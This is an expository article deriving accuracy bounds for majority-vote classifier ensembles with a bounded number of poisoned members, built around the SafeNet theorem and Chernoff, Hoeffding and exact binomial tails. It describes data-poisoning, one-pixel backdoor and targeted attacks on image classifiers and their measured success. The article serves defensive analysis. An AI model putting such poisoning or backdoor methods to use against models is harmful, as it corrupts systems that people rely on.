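# Accuracy guarantees for majority-vote ensembles with a bounded number of poisoned members

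## Voting ensembles, poisoned members and what an accuracy guarantee says

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A digit reader, for example, has ten classes, the numerals 0 to 9. A voting ensemble is a set of classifiers, called *members*, that all receive the same input and produce one answer by counting votes. People build ensembles because members make different mistakes. If one digit reader takes a smudged 7 for a 1 and most of the others read it correctly, the ensemble still answers 7. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025) calls this correction of individual errors the core hypothesis of ensemble learning.

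The same counting gives some protection against sabotage. An attacker who controls only a few members can be outvoted by the accurate ones. Under certain assumptions, one can calculate a lower limit on the probability that the vote is right, whatever the attacker's members do.

Majority rule and plurality rule are easy to confuse. Under majority rule, a class needs more than half of the votes to win, while under plurality rule it needs only more votes than any other class. Barnett, in *The French Connection* (2020), translates an example from 1785 in which 60 voters give three candidates 23, 19 and 18 votes. The first candidate has a plurality, but nobody has the 31 votes needed for a majority. Ties aside, the rules agree when there are two classes but can give different results when there are ten. Machine learning papers often use "majority voting" to mean that the most common class wins.

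A cautious analysis counts the vote as correct only when the correct class gets more than half of the votes, which can overstate the risk of error. Suppose 20 classifiers label an image of a 7. Eight label it correctly, and the other twelve split evenly between 1, 4 and 9. Plurality rule gives the right answer, but the vote would count as a failure under the cautious analysis.

### How an attacker gets votes

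In data poisoning, an attacker uses control over part of a model's training data to change what the model does. For example, an attacker might add thousands of scam messages labeled "not spam" to a spam filter's training set. NIST, the US standards institute, lists poisoning among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, study poisoning when several data owners, such as hospitals, want a joint classifier without showing one another their records. The usual approach is to train a single model on everyone's data under cryptographic protection, which keeps the data private but makes bad samples hard to spot. The researchers tested two attacks on such a model, using images of the digits 1 and 7 split among 20 owners.

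One was a backdoor attack. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour planted in a model, and the *trigger* is the input pattern that sets it off. Here the trigger was a single white pixel in the top left corner, and the attacker wanted the model to read every 1 with that pixel as a 7. Poisoning the data of one owner out of 20 was enough to make the model misread all 100 test images the attacker had chosen. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 99%, so a routine accuracy check would not have detected the attack.

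The other was a targeted attack, which needs no trigger. The attacker picks particular inputs and feeds the model wrong labels for only those. A forger who wants only one specific cheque misread would choose this method. With one poisoned owner, 98% of the chosen images were misclassified, even though the attacker had picked images that a separate model classified correctly and with high confidence. This attack was easier to notice, because overall accuracy fell by about ten points.

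SafeNet, the system that Chaudhari and colleagues propose, replaces the single model with an ensemble. Each owner trains a model on their own data and the models vote, so an owner with bad data spoils only one vote. A *poisoned member* is a model that the attacker controls or has corrupted through its training data. Every other model is a *clean member*. The analysis assumes that poisoned members can vote however the attacker likes, so it does not depend on which attack produced them.

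Four symbols are enough to describe the situation:

- m is the number of members.
- t is the largest number of them that may be poisoned, so at least m − t are clean.
- p is an upper limit on the probability that a clean member misclassifies an input.
- X is the number of clean members that are wrong on a given input.

Suppose 20 digit readers (m = 20) vote on a scan of a 7. An attacker controls four of them (t = 4), and all four output 1. Let X be the number of the 16 clean readers that misread the scan. If X = 3, the correct answer wins 13 to 7. If X = 6, the vote is tied 10 to 10, which counts as a failure in this analysis. The ensemble can therefore tolerate at most five clean errors, compared with nine if no members were poisoned. In general, the *failure event* is X + t ≥ m/2.

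The attacker fixes t at the start, but X remains uncertain, and accuracy depends only on how often X is too large.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest answer comes from the study of juries and elections. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a long essay applying probability theory to collective decisions. According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures* (2020), he wanted to give people sufficient assurance that the decisions of juries and electorates are correct.

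The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his result. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. Suppose also that each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently. Then, as the group grows through odd sizes, which avoid ties, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1.

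For example, suppose three voters are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, where the factor of 3 counts the voters who could be the one in error. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so voting reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

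Adding two more voters raises the figure to 99.1%. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the general case from the fact that two extra votes can change the outcome only if the two sides were one vote apart. Two correct votes fix a decision that was wrong by one vote, and two incorrect votes overturn a decision that was right by one vote. In the example, the extra votes fix about 2.2% of all decisions and overturn about 0.2% that were right. As long as voters are right more often than wrong, the extra votes fix more decisions than they spoil.

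Majority voting lowers accuracy when independent voters are each right less than half the time. For example, three such voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

Dietterich applies the same arithmetic to classifiers instead of people in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000). If the classifiers err independently and at the same rate, the number of wrong votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The chance of a wrong majority is the sum of the binomial probabilities for every count of wrong votes above half the number of classifiers.

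The assumptions are demanding. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely right than wrong, they act independently, each picks exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Condorcet jury theorem* adds one that Condorcet left implicit, that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent defendant as to free a guilty one. For a digit reader, this would mean 1s and 7s are equally hard to read.

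Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. It requires that knowing whether some voters are wrong doesn't help predict whether the others are. Keeping voters apart doesn't guarantee this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, jurors who never speak to each other may still hear the same lying witness, and then they tend to err together. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to err together for much the same reason.

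### What a poisoned minority changes

The voters in Condorcet's jury theorem make mistakes independently, so the majority tends to be correct even when some of them are wrong. But an attacker can make all the poisoned members of an ensemble err on the same input and vote for the same wrong class.

Suppose each clean reader among the 20 digit readers is wrong on 20% of inputs, independently of the others. With no attacker, ten or more of the 20 are wrong on only 0.26% of inputs. If four readers are switched off, the remaining 16 fail, by error or by tie, on 0.70% of inputs. If the attacker instead makes those four always vote for the wrong class, six clean errors are enough for a failure, which happens on 8.2% of inputs. Most of the damage therefore comes from the four votes that are always wrong, rather than from the loss of four good votes.

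The attack also raises the accuracy that clean members need. Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are right more than half the time. If clean members are right 60% of the time, an ensemble of 20 with no attacker fails on 24% of inputs. With four members poisoned, the 16 clean members cast 6.4 wrong votes on average and the attacker casts four. That makes 10.4 wrong votes out of 20, and the ensemble fails on 67% of inputs. Enlarging the ensemble does not help if the attacker still controls a fifth of it, because 52% of the votes are still wrong on average, and a larger ensemble is more likely to return the wrong result.

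In the worst case, the four poisoned members vote wrong on every input, but a real attacker may prefer an attack that is harder to notice. Members with a backdoor can vote correctly on ordinary inputs and then all vote wrong when an input contains the trigger. For those inputs, the calculation that assumes four certain wrong votes applies, however accurate the members seemed beforehand.

Condorcet first assumed that voters have equal insight, do not influence one another and all vote in good faith. Later in the essay, he considered unequal insight, influence and "the bad faith of some" (in Barnett's translation), because he thought the theory could not otherwise apply in practice.

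### A measurement, a conditional bound and a certificate

Claims that an ensemble is "accurate under poisoning" can mean quite different things, and the SafeNet paper contains examples of each.

A *measured accuracy* is the share of test inputs that an ensemble classified correctly in an experiment. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Chaudhari and colleagues measured 80.05% for a single owner's model and 89.48% for the ensemble when there was no attack. Their backdoor attack never succeeded against an ensemble of models that read 1s and 7s, with up to nine of the 20 owners poisoned. These results describe particular data and particular attacks, and a different attacker might do better.

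A *conditional bound* is a lower limit, derived from stated premises, on the probability that the vote is correct. The SafeNet theorem gives such a bound. If at most t members are poisoned, and the clean members err independently, each with probability at most p, then the vote is correct with at least a certain probability, which depends mainly on m, t and p. The bound holds however the poisoned members behave. If a premise is false, though, the true probability may be lower than the bound.

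An accuracy figure that depends on an assumption can differ widely from the measured accuracy, even without an attacker. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If they erred independently, a majority of them would be right 94.3% of the time. But all three ran on the same underlying model, and the measured figure was 87.7%.

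A probability of this kind also describes votes in general, before a particular vote is counted. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right with probability 93.8%, but if the count is 8 to 6, the probability drops to 84.5%. A user who sees a close vote should therefore trust it less than the general figure suggests.

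A *certificate* applies to one input and is calculated from the votes actually cast on it. The *vote gap* is the number of votes for the leading class minus the number for the runner-up. If 20 members split 15 to 5, the gap is ten, and changing any four votes still leaves the leader ahead by at least 11 to 9. If they split 14 to 6, four changes can produce a tie. In general, the result stays the same if the number of changed votes is less than half the gap. The calculation doesn't use an error rate or assume independence, so the certificate is much harder to undermine than the bound.

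However, the certificate shows only that the prediction would have been the same had up to four members voted differently. The prediction may still be wrong. If twenty clean members all misread the same smudged 7 as a 1, their wrong answer gets the strongest certificate available. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats stability and accuracy separately. One of its theorems shows that an ensemble's answer stays the same under small changes to an input if a strict majority of the members give the same answer and keep it under those changes. Its separate result on accuracy assumes that the members' errors are independent, which the paper calls an idealization.

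If at most t of an ensemble's m members are poisoned, only the conditional bound gives a probability that the vote is right, whatever the poisoned members do. The bound depends on assumptions about the clean members, so we need to know how accurate they must be, and how independent their errors must be, for the vote to be right with a stated probability.

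## Deriving the bound step by step

Theorem 6 of the SafeNet paper assumes full independence and gives a formula for accuracy. The formula follows from a count of votes and one standard inequality from probability theory.

### SafeNet and its accuracy theorem

Chaudhari and colleagues presented SafeNet at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning in 2023. Each data owner sets aside part of its data for testing (a tenth, in the experiments) and trains a model locally on the rest. The owner then splits the model and the test data into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers, so that no single server can read the model or the data. The servers use secure multiparty computation (cryptographic methods for calculating with data without revealing it) to measure each model's accuracy on the pooled test data and drop any model that scores below a threshold, φ. When a client submits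 an input, the remaining models vote and the client receives the most common class.

The attacker can poison up to t of the m owners and can also take over some of the servers. The cryptography deals with the corrupt servers, so they play no part in the accuracy theorem. The theorem has three premises:

- The number of poisoned owners, t, is below m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)).
- The clean models err independently, each with probability at most p.
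- The pooled test set is large enough for every clean model to pass the filter with probability at least 1 − ε.

The ensemble then classifies a new input correctly with probability at least

(1 − ε)(1 − exp(−δ'²μ'/(2 + δ')))

where μ' = (m − t)p and δ' = (m − 2t)/(2μ') − 1.

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The quantity μ' is the expected number of clean errors on an input if every clean member errs as often as the premises allow. The quantity δ' is a safety margin. The vote fails only if the clean members make at least 1 + δ' times the expected number of errors, so if δ' = 2, they have to make three times as many as expected.

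### Counting the votes

The proof starts by assuming that all t poisoned models get past the filter and vote for a wrong class on the given input. This is the worst case, because t members have only t votes.

The assumption also covers milder cases. If the attacker has poisoned fewer than t owners, some of the votes that the proof counts as certainly wrong come from clean members and are usually right. If the filter removes a poisoned model, the ensemble becomes slightly safer. With 20 members, four of them poisoned, six errors by clean members cause a failure. Removing one poisoned model leaves 19 members, three of them poisoned, and a failure then takes seven errors by clean members.

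With t votes certainly wrong, the failure event X + t ≥ m/2 becomes X ≥ k, where k = m/2 − t is the failure threshold. The attacker now affects the calculation only through k and the number of clean members, m − t. We still need to find how often at least k clean members err on the same input.

If each of the m − t clean members errs with probability p, independently of the others, then X follows a binomial distribution with mean μ' = (m − t)p. The published proof uses the word "uncorrelated" for the errors at this step, but the binomial distribution requires independence, a stronger property that the theorem does assume.

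The value p only needs to be an upper bound on the clean members' true error rates. *Chernoff Bounds Cheat Sheet* (Kesselheim, 2016) states the Chernoff bound for any μ at least as large as the true mean, so overestimating the error rate gives a weaker but still valid guarantee.

Adding up the binomial probabilities for k, k + 1 and so on gives the exact failure probability in the worst case. But the sum doesn't easily show how that probability depends on m, t and p, so the Chernoff bound replaces the sum with a single expression.

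### The Chernoff step, with 20 members and four poisoned

If m = 20, t = 4 and p = 0.1, the 16 clean members make μ' = 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 errors on average. The failure threshold is k = 10 − 4 = 6.

The derivation begins with Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average. If the members together make 1.6 errors per input on average, they can make six or more on at most 1.6/6 of inputs, or about 27%, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above 1.6.

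This limit is weak because it doesn't use independence. It would hold even if the clean members always erred together. The Chernoff bound uses independence by applying Markov's inequality to a quantity that grows much faster than X. *Chernoff bounds, and some applications* (Goemans and Orecchia, 2014) proves it roughly as follows.

Each input gets the score w^X, where w is greater than 1 and X is the number of clean members that err on it. An input with no clean errors scores 1, and each clean error multiplies the score by w. With w = 3.75, an input with six clean errors scores 3.75⁶, or about 2,781. If the average score is far below 2,781, then by Markov's inequality, inputs with six or more clean errors must be rare.

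Each member contributes a factor of 3.75 to the score when it is wrong, which happens 10% of the time, and a factor of 1 otherwise. Its average factor is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 3.75 = 1.275. Since 1 + y is never more than e^y, this is at most e^0.275, or about 1.317. Because the members err independently, the average score is the product of their average factors. For 16 members, this is at most e^4.4, or about 81.5.

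A score that averages at most 81.5 can reach 2,781 on at most 81.5/2,781 of inputs, which is 2.9%. The average stays this low because the members err independently. If they tended to err together, inputs with many errors would be more common, and the very high scores of those inputs could raise the average far above 81.5.

The same steps work for any m, t and p. The average score is at most exp(μ'(w − 1)), so

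P(X ≥ k) ≤ exp(μ'(w − 1))/w^k.

This holds for every w greater than 1, and the best choice is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = k/μ', which equals 1 + δ'. That is where 3.75 came from: it is 6/1.6. The result is

P(X ≥ k) ≤ (e^δ'/(1 + δ')^(1 + δ'))^μ'.

SafeNet's formula is a simpler version of this expression. The natural logarithm of 1 + δ' is at least δ'/(1 + δ'/2), and substituting the fraction for the logarithm gives

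P(X ≥ k) ≤ exp(−δ'²μ'/(2 + δ')).

In the example, δ' = 3.75 − 1 = 2.75. The exponent is 2.75² × 1.6/4.75, or 2.547, and exp(−2.547) = 0.078. So the vote fails on at most 7.8% of inputs and is right on at least 92.2%. The simplification raises the failure bound from 2.9% to 7.8%. Sharper tail bounds than either exist.

The exponent looks less mysterious when written in terms of k. Since k = (1 + δ')μ', a little algebra turns it into

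(k − μ')²/(k + μ').

The numerator is the squared difference between the number of clean errors that causes a failure and the expected number. In the example, it is 4.4², and 4.4²/7.6 = 2.547, as before.

Doubling both m and t doubles k and μ', which doubles the exponent and so squares the failure bound. Going from 20 members with four poisoned to 40 with eight poisoned lowers the bound from 7.8% to 0.6%. With 100 members and 20 poisoned, it is about three in a million. The bound also depends heavily on the accuracy of the clean members. In the ensemble of 20 with four poisoned, cutting p from 10% to 5% lowers the bound to 1.9%, while raising p to 20% increases it to 43%.

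### Where the factor 1 − ε comes from

The calculation so far assumes that all m − t clean models are in the ensemble. But the filter could drop a clean model by mistake, for example because the attacker's share of the pooled test data is mislabeled. If it dropped two of the 16 clean models in the example, five errors among the remaining 14 would cause a failure.

Chaudhari and colleagues prove separately that, with enough test data, the filter keeps every clean model with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem multiplies 1 − ε by the probability that the vote is right when all the clean models are present. This counts the vote as wrong whenever the filter removes even one clean model. If ε = 0.01, the guarantee in the example drops from 92.2% to 0.99 × 92.2%, or 91.2%.

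The two factors describe different kinds of chance, because the filter runs once, when the owners set up the ensemble, whereas the vote happens for every input. The ensemble has the 92.2% guarantee for as long as the other premises hold, unless the filter dropped a clean model, in which case it doesn't have the guarantee on any input. So a 1% chance of a filtering mistake doesn't mean that an extra 1% of inputs will go wrong, although multiplying the two factors can give that impression.

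### How many poisoned members the theorem allows

The Chernoff bound covers only the chance of landing above the mean, so it requires δ' to be greater than zero. In other words, the failure threshold has to exceed the expected number of clean errors:

m/2 − t > (m − t)p.

Solving for t gives the tolerance condition t < m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)). With 20 members and p = 0.1, the right-hand side is 8.9, so the theorem allows up to eight poisoned members.

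The condition holds exactly when the clean members cast more than m/2 correct votes on average, that is, when (m − t)(1 − p) > m/2. An equivalent form is easier to remember: the clean share of the ensemble times the accuracy of the clean members must be greater than 50%. In the worked example, 80% of the members are clean and those members are 90% accurate, so the product is 72%.

The same inequality, solved for p, gives the error rate that clean members must stay below:

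| Poisoned share of the ensemble | p must be below | Clean errors that 20 members can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.444 | 7 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.286 | 3 |
| 40% | 0.167 | 1 |
| 45% | 0.091 | 0 |

The condition is symmetric in the poisoned share and the error rate, so the table can also be read in reverse. For instance, if clean members err on 37.5% of inputs, the poisoned share must be below 20%.

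A clean majority is necessary but not sufficient. If half the members are poisoned, their votes alone are enough to make the vote fail, however good the others are. Now suppose 11 of 20 members are clean and each is right 90% of the time. The product is 55% × 90% = 49.5%, just short of what the condition requires. The nine poisoned votes are all wrong, so a single clean error produces a tie, which counts as a failure. All 11 clean members are right together on only 31% of inputs, so the vote fails on the other 69%.

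Meeting the condition also does not ensure a useful guarantee. When t is close to the limit, δ' is close to zero, so the exponential is close to 1 and the guaranteed accuracy is close to zero. An ensemble of 20 with p = 0.1 and eight poisoned members satisfies the condition, but the theorem guarantees only 18% accuracy. The main text of the SafeNet paper gives an informal version, in which the ensemble is right "with high probability" if t is at most the limit. The formal theorem supports that only when t is well below the limit or the ensemble is large.

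The paper's example of choosing parameters shows the difference. Ten owners hold photos of clothing, and at most two of them are poisoned. The paper derives the requirement that p be below 0.375, the same figure as in the table. In the experiments, a single owner's model misclassified 28.3% of clothing photos, which is below this limit. But if all the clean models had that error rate, the expected number of clean errors would be 2.27, close to the failure threshold of 3, and the formula would guarantee an accuracy of only about 10%, even before multiplying by 1 − ε. The ensemble did much better in practice. It classified 83% of photos correctly without an attack, and having three poisoned owners did not make the backdoor attack more successful. Anyone using the theorem to plan an ensemble should therefore calculate the guaranteed probability as well as check the tolerance condition.

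### Clean members with different error rates

The theorem uses a single number, p, as an upper limit on the error rate of every clean member, which can make the failure bound looser than necessary. Suppose eight of the 16 clean members never err and the other eight err on 20% of inputs. Then p is 20%, although the average error rate is only 10%, and the formula gives a failure bound of 43%.

The Chernoff step needs only the average error rate of the clean members. Goemans and Orecchia prove their theorem for independent events with different probabilities. A member with error rate pᵢ contributes a factor of at most exp(pᵢ(w − 1)) to the average score. Multiplying these factors adds their exponents, so the bound depends only on the sum of the error rates, which is the expected number of clean errors. In this example the sum is 1.6, the same as when every clean member errs on 10% of inputs,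 so the failure bound is 7.8% rather than 43%.

Using the average is safe because it includes every clean member's errors, so a member that is worse than the rest raises it. The members must still err independently, and the average must be taken over the clean members only.

In most cases, members with uneven error rates are safer than members with equal rates and the same average, so the coarseness of the Chernoff bound does not usually hide an extra risk. Two members that each err independently on 10% of inputs are both wrong on 1% of them. If one never errs and the other errs on 20%, the average is the same but they are never both wrong. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) reviews the general result, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956. Among all sets of independent error rates with the same average, equal rates spread the number of errors most widely, and therefore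 give the largest chance of reaching any threshold at least one above the mean number of errors.

Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, applies Hoeffding's result to voting. If the average competence of n voters is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n), a group whose members differ in competence is at least as likely to reach the right majority decision as a group with the same average whose members are all equally competent. Kanazawa presents this as an argument for diversity of opinion in democracies.

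That small margin matters in small groups. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give the example of three voters, one always right and two right 28% of the time. Their average competence is 52%, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time, because a correct majority also needs at least one of the two weaker voters to be right. If all three voters were right 52% of the time, the majority would be right 53% of the time. The Chernoff bound still holds for the uneven group, but only because it guarantees almost nothing this close to the limit.

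### The same bound without an attacker

If t = 0, every member is clean, the failure threshold is m/2 and the tolerance condition becomes p < 1/2, the same requirement as in Condorcet's jury theorem. The failure bound simplifies to

exp(−m(1/2 − p)²/(1/2 + p)).

This is a version of the standard guarantee for voting ensembles. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, prove that guarantee as their Theorem 3, remarking that authors often state it without a proof. They consider M classifiers that choose between two classes and err independently, each with probability at most p_max, which is below one half. The majority is then wrong with probability at most

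exp(−2((M + 1)/2 − M·p_max)²/M).

Hauptvogel and Igel's M and p_max are the m and p of the SafeNet theorem, and (M + 1)/2 is the number of wrong votes that makes a majority when M is odd. The numerator is again the squared difference between the number of errors needed for a failure and the expected number. The denominator differs because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which is related to the Chernoff bound but depends on the number of voters, whereas SafeNet's version depends on the expected number of errors.

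With t = 0, SafeNet's theorem is the same kind of statement as Hauptvogel and Igel's bound, but the two formulas give different values. For 21 members that each err on 10% of inputs, SafeNet's limits the failure probability to 0.37% and Hauptvogel and Igel's limits it to 0.05%. Both assume that errors are independent, which Hauptvogel and Igel call idealized and not realistic.

The argument doesn't depend on the kind of voter. *Debate or Vote* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality in the same way for language-model agents that answer a question separately and then vote, again assuming they are independent and right more than half the time.

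Compared with the standard guarantee, what SafeNet's theorem adds is the t votes that are certain to be wrong.

### Beyond the tolerance condition

When t reaches the limit, δ' is zero and the formula guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%, which is true of any classifier. Past the limit, δ' is negative and the Chernoff bound no longer applies.

When the tolerance condition fails, the formula can still produce a number, but it may be badly misleading. Suppose an ensemble has 20 members, four of them poisoned, and the clean members are wrong 90% of the time. Then δ' is −0.58. The formula squares δ' in the numerator, so the minus sign disappears and the result is a guaranteed accuracy of 97% for an ensemble that is almost never right. A program that evaluates the bound therefore has to check the tolerance condition first.

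An ensemble can still be correct when the guarantee does not hold. Poisoned members may vote correctly on inputs without the trigger, and under plurality rule the correct class can win with less than half of the votes. Even if every poisoned vote is wrong, a small ensemble can be right more often than its average member. Owen and colleagues consider five voters, three who are right 80% of the time and two who are never right. This corresponds to an ensemble with m = 5, t = 2 and p = 0.2. The tolerance condition fails because 60% × 80% is only 48%, but the majority is right whenever all three competent voters are, which happens 51.2% of the time.

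This small advantage disappears as the group grows. Owen and colleagues prove that Condorcet's theorem also holds for independent voters of unequal competence, with their average competence replacing the shared accuracy. If the average stays below one half, the probability of a correct majority approaches 0. When an ensemble's poisoned members are always wrong, its average competence is the clean share multiplied by the clean accuracy, which exceeds one half exactly when the tolerance condition holds.

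If the poisoned share stays at 40%, the clean error rate stays at 20%, and every poisoned vote is wrong, an ensemble of five members is right 51.2% of the time. Accuracy falls to 39.8% with 25 members, 26.0% with 105, and about 7% with 505. To improve such an ensemble, its owners would have to lower the poisoned share or train more accurate clean members.

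## How loose the bound is

Even when every premise of the SafeNet theorem holds, its guarantee can be far below the true worst-case accuracy, because the Chernoff bound replaces an exact probability with a larger number that is easier to write down. For the ensemble of 20 with four poisoned members and p = 0.1, the theorem limits the failure probability to 7.8%. If the poisoned members always vote wrong and each clean member errs on exactly 10% of inputs, the vote fails on 0.33% of inputs, so the bound is about 24 times the true failure rate.

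### Comparing the tail bounds

Six errors among the 16 clean members are enough for the ensemble to fail. These members make exactly six errors on 0.279% of inputs, seven on 0.044%, and eight or more on 0.006%. The exact failure rate is the sum of these, about 0.33%.

Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, collects the standard alternatives to this sum. The table compares five of them, writing n for the number of clean members, m − t, and r for k/n, the share of clean members that must err to cause a failure. D stands for the relative entropy, a measure of how far r lies from p:

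D = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

In the example, r = 6/16 = 0.375 and D = 0.268. The last column gives the smallest ensemble size, tested in steps of five, at which each method guarantees 99% accuracy when a fifth of the members are poisoned and p = 0.1.

| Method | Limit on the failure probability | 20 members, 4 poisoned | Members needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial tail | sum of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ from j = k to n | 0.33% | 15 |
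| Relative-entropy Chernoff | exp(−nD) | 1.4% | 25 |
| Full multiplicative Chernoff | (e^δ'/(1 + δ')^(1 + δ'))^μ' | 2.9% | 30 |
| McDiarmid's variant | exp(−δ'²μ'/(2 + 2δ'/3)) | 4.3% | 30 |
| SafeNet's multiplicative form | exp(−δ'²μ'/(2 + δ')) | 7.8% | 40 |
| Hoeffding | exp(−2n(r − p)²) | 8.9% | 40 |

The four Chernoff rows differ only in their approximations. In the derivation of SafeNet's formula, each clean member multiplied the average score by 0.9 + 0.1w, and an exponential then replaced that factor. The relative-entropy form keeps the factor. The best w is then 5.4, which makes the factor 1.44 and the bound 1.44¹⁶/5.4⁶, or 1.4%. Replacing the factor with the exponential raises the bound to 2.9%, and then replacing the logarithm with a fraction raises it to 7.8%. McDiarmid's variant uses a more accurate fraction, so its bound rises less at the last step.

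Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use because it depends only on the number of clean members and the gap between r and p, but it doesn't account for how little the error count varies when errors are rare. If the clean members in the example were 99% accurate, the vote would fail on about seven inputs in a billion. Hoeffding's limit on the failure rate would be 1.4%, SafeNet's 0.4%, and the relative-entropy limit about 36 in a billion.

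The relative-entropy form is never worse than the other formulas in the table. Hoeffding's form is tighter than SafeNet's exactly when r + p exceeds one half. With no attacker, r is one half, so Hoeffding's is always tighter, which is why Hauptvogel and Igel's bound was tighter for 21 clean members. With a fifth of the members poisoned, Hoeffding's is tighter only if p is above 0.125. Once more than a third are poisoned, SafeNet's is tighter at every error rate the theorem allows.

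Hoeffding's inequality is even looser when votes carry unequal weights. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich weight each expert's vote by the log-odds that the expert is right. If one expert is far more reliable than the rest, the group should almost never err, yet Hoeffding's bound on the probability of error stays well above zero because that expert's weight dominates both the numerator and denominator of the fraction in the exponent. They call the inequality "far too crude" for this purpose and use a sharper one that adapts to each expert's accuracy.

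### When to compute the exact tail

For an ensemble of 20, the exact sum has 11 terms, which a spreadsheet can add. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) argues for exact calculation in a related problem, estimating a classifier's true error rate from a test set. He describes the looser formulas as convenient when no computer is at hand. In his example, a classifier gets 38 of 100 test cases wrong. The square-root form of the Chernoff bound puts its true error rate between 26% and 50%, while the exact binomial calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. The advantage of exact calculation grows as errors become rarer.

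When m, t and p are known, it is better to compute the exact tail probability, which gives a stronger guarantee than the bound under the same assumptions.

A formula is still better for seeing how the failure probability scales with the number of members, m. With a fifth of the members poisoned and p = 0.1, the relative-entropy bound is exp(−0.214m), so every ten extra members divide it by about 8.5. SafeNet's bound is exp(−0.127m), which ten extra members divide by only 3.6. Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022) note in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* that the relative-entropy bound has the correct exponential rate of decay, although its ratio to the true probability can still grow without limit.

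With 100 members, 20 of them poisoned, the true failure probability is about six in 100 billion. The relative-entropy limit is nine times too high, compared with four times at 20 members. SafeNet's limit of three in a million is about 50,000 times too high, because its exponent is wrong and the error compounds with every member added.

Zhu and colleagues also derive formulas for upper and lower bounds on the true probability that never differ by more than a factor of 89/44, or about two. In the example of 20, the bounds are 0.332% and 0.329%, which gives the exact value to within about 0.003 percentage points. These bounds suit calculations that need a formula with little slack.

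Without an attacker, and with m even, the relative-entropy form of the bound simplifies to (4p(1 − p))^(m/2), which depends only on the size of the ensemble and the variance of a single vote. *Central Binomial Tail Bounds* (2009) shows that this overestimates the true probability by a factor of at least about 1.7 for 20 members, and that this minimum rises towards two as m grows. The actual factor can be much larger. For 20 members and p = 0.1 it is about five, and it grows as members are added.

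### How many members are enough

Owners who plan with a loose bound overestimate how many members they need. Suppose a group of hospitals expects a fifth of its members to be poisoned, trusts that clean models err on at most 10% of inputs, and wants 99% accuracy. By the exact tail, ten members are too few, since the vote could fail on 3.8% of inputs, but 15 are enough (0.43%). The relative-entropy form gives 25 and SafeNet's published form gives 40, so a planner who relied on SafeNet's form would look for 25 more hospitals than the group needs, or give up.

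Some of that excess is easy to remove. With 35 members, seven of them poisoned, the failure threshold is 10.5 clean errors. The number of errors must be whole, so the threshold can be raised to 11. Putting 11 into SafeNet's form lowers the limit from 1.2% to 0.8%, so 35 members are enough.

The size of an ensemble is often fixed in advance, and the number of poisoned members the owners can claim to withstand then depends on the method. With 20 members, p = 0.1 and the same 99% target, SafeNet's form allows one poisoned member, the relative-entropy form three and the exact tail four. All of these figures omit the factor 1 − ε for filter mistakes.

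### The clothing example

Chaudhari and colleagues used clothing photos from Fashion-MNIST for their parameter example. The example has ten owners, at most two of them poisoned, and a single owner's model misclassified 28.32% of the photos. The guarantees below are calculated as if no clean model had a higher error rate, although some owners' models may well be worse.

SafeNet's form of the bound guarantees an accuracy of only about 10% here, the relative-entropy form 15%, and the exact binomial tail 59%. No Chernoff bound is of much use this close to the tolerance limit. As the expected number of errors approaches the failure threshold, each formula's upper bound on the failure probability approaches 100%, while the actual probability is closer to a half (41% in this case).

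On ordinary photos, the ensemble's measured accuracy was much higher than 59%. It was 83.26% without an attack and 84.36% in an experiment with one poisoned owner. Poisoned models usually vote correctly on such photos, but the 59% bound applies to photos on which both poisoned models vote wrong, so the backdoor results are the closer comparison.

In that attack, poisoned owners tried to make the classifier classify any T-shirt with the trigger as trousers. With one poisoned owner, the attack succeeded on every chosen photo against a model trained jointly on all the data, but on none against the ensemble. The researchers also tried a stronger backdoor attack, in which the attacker could corrupt a different set of owners for each photo and change their models at will. The ensemble withstood it with as many as four of the ten owners poisoned.

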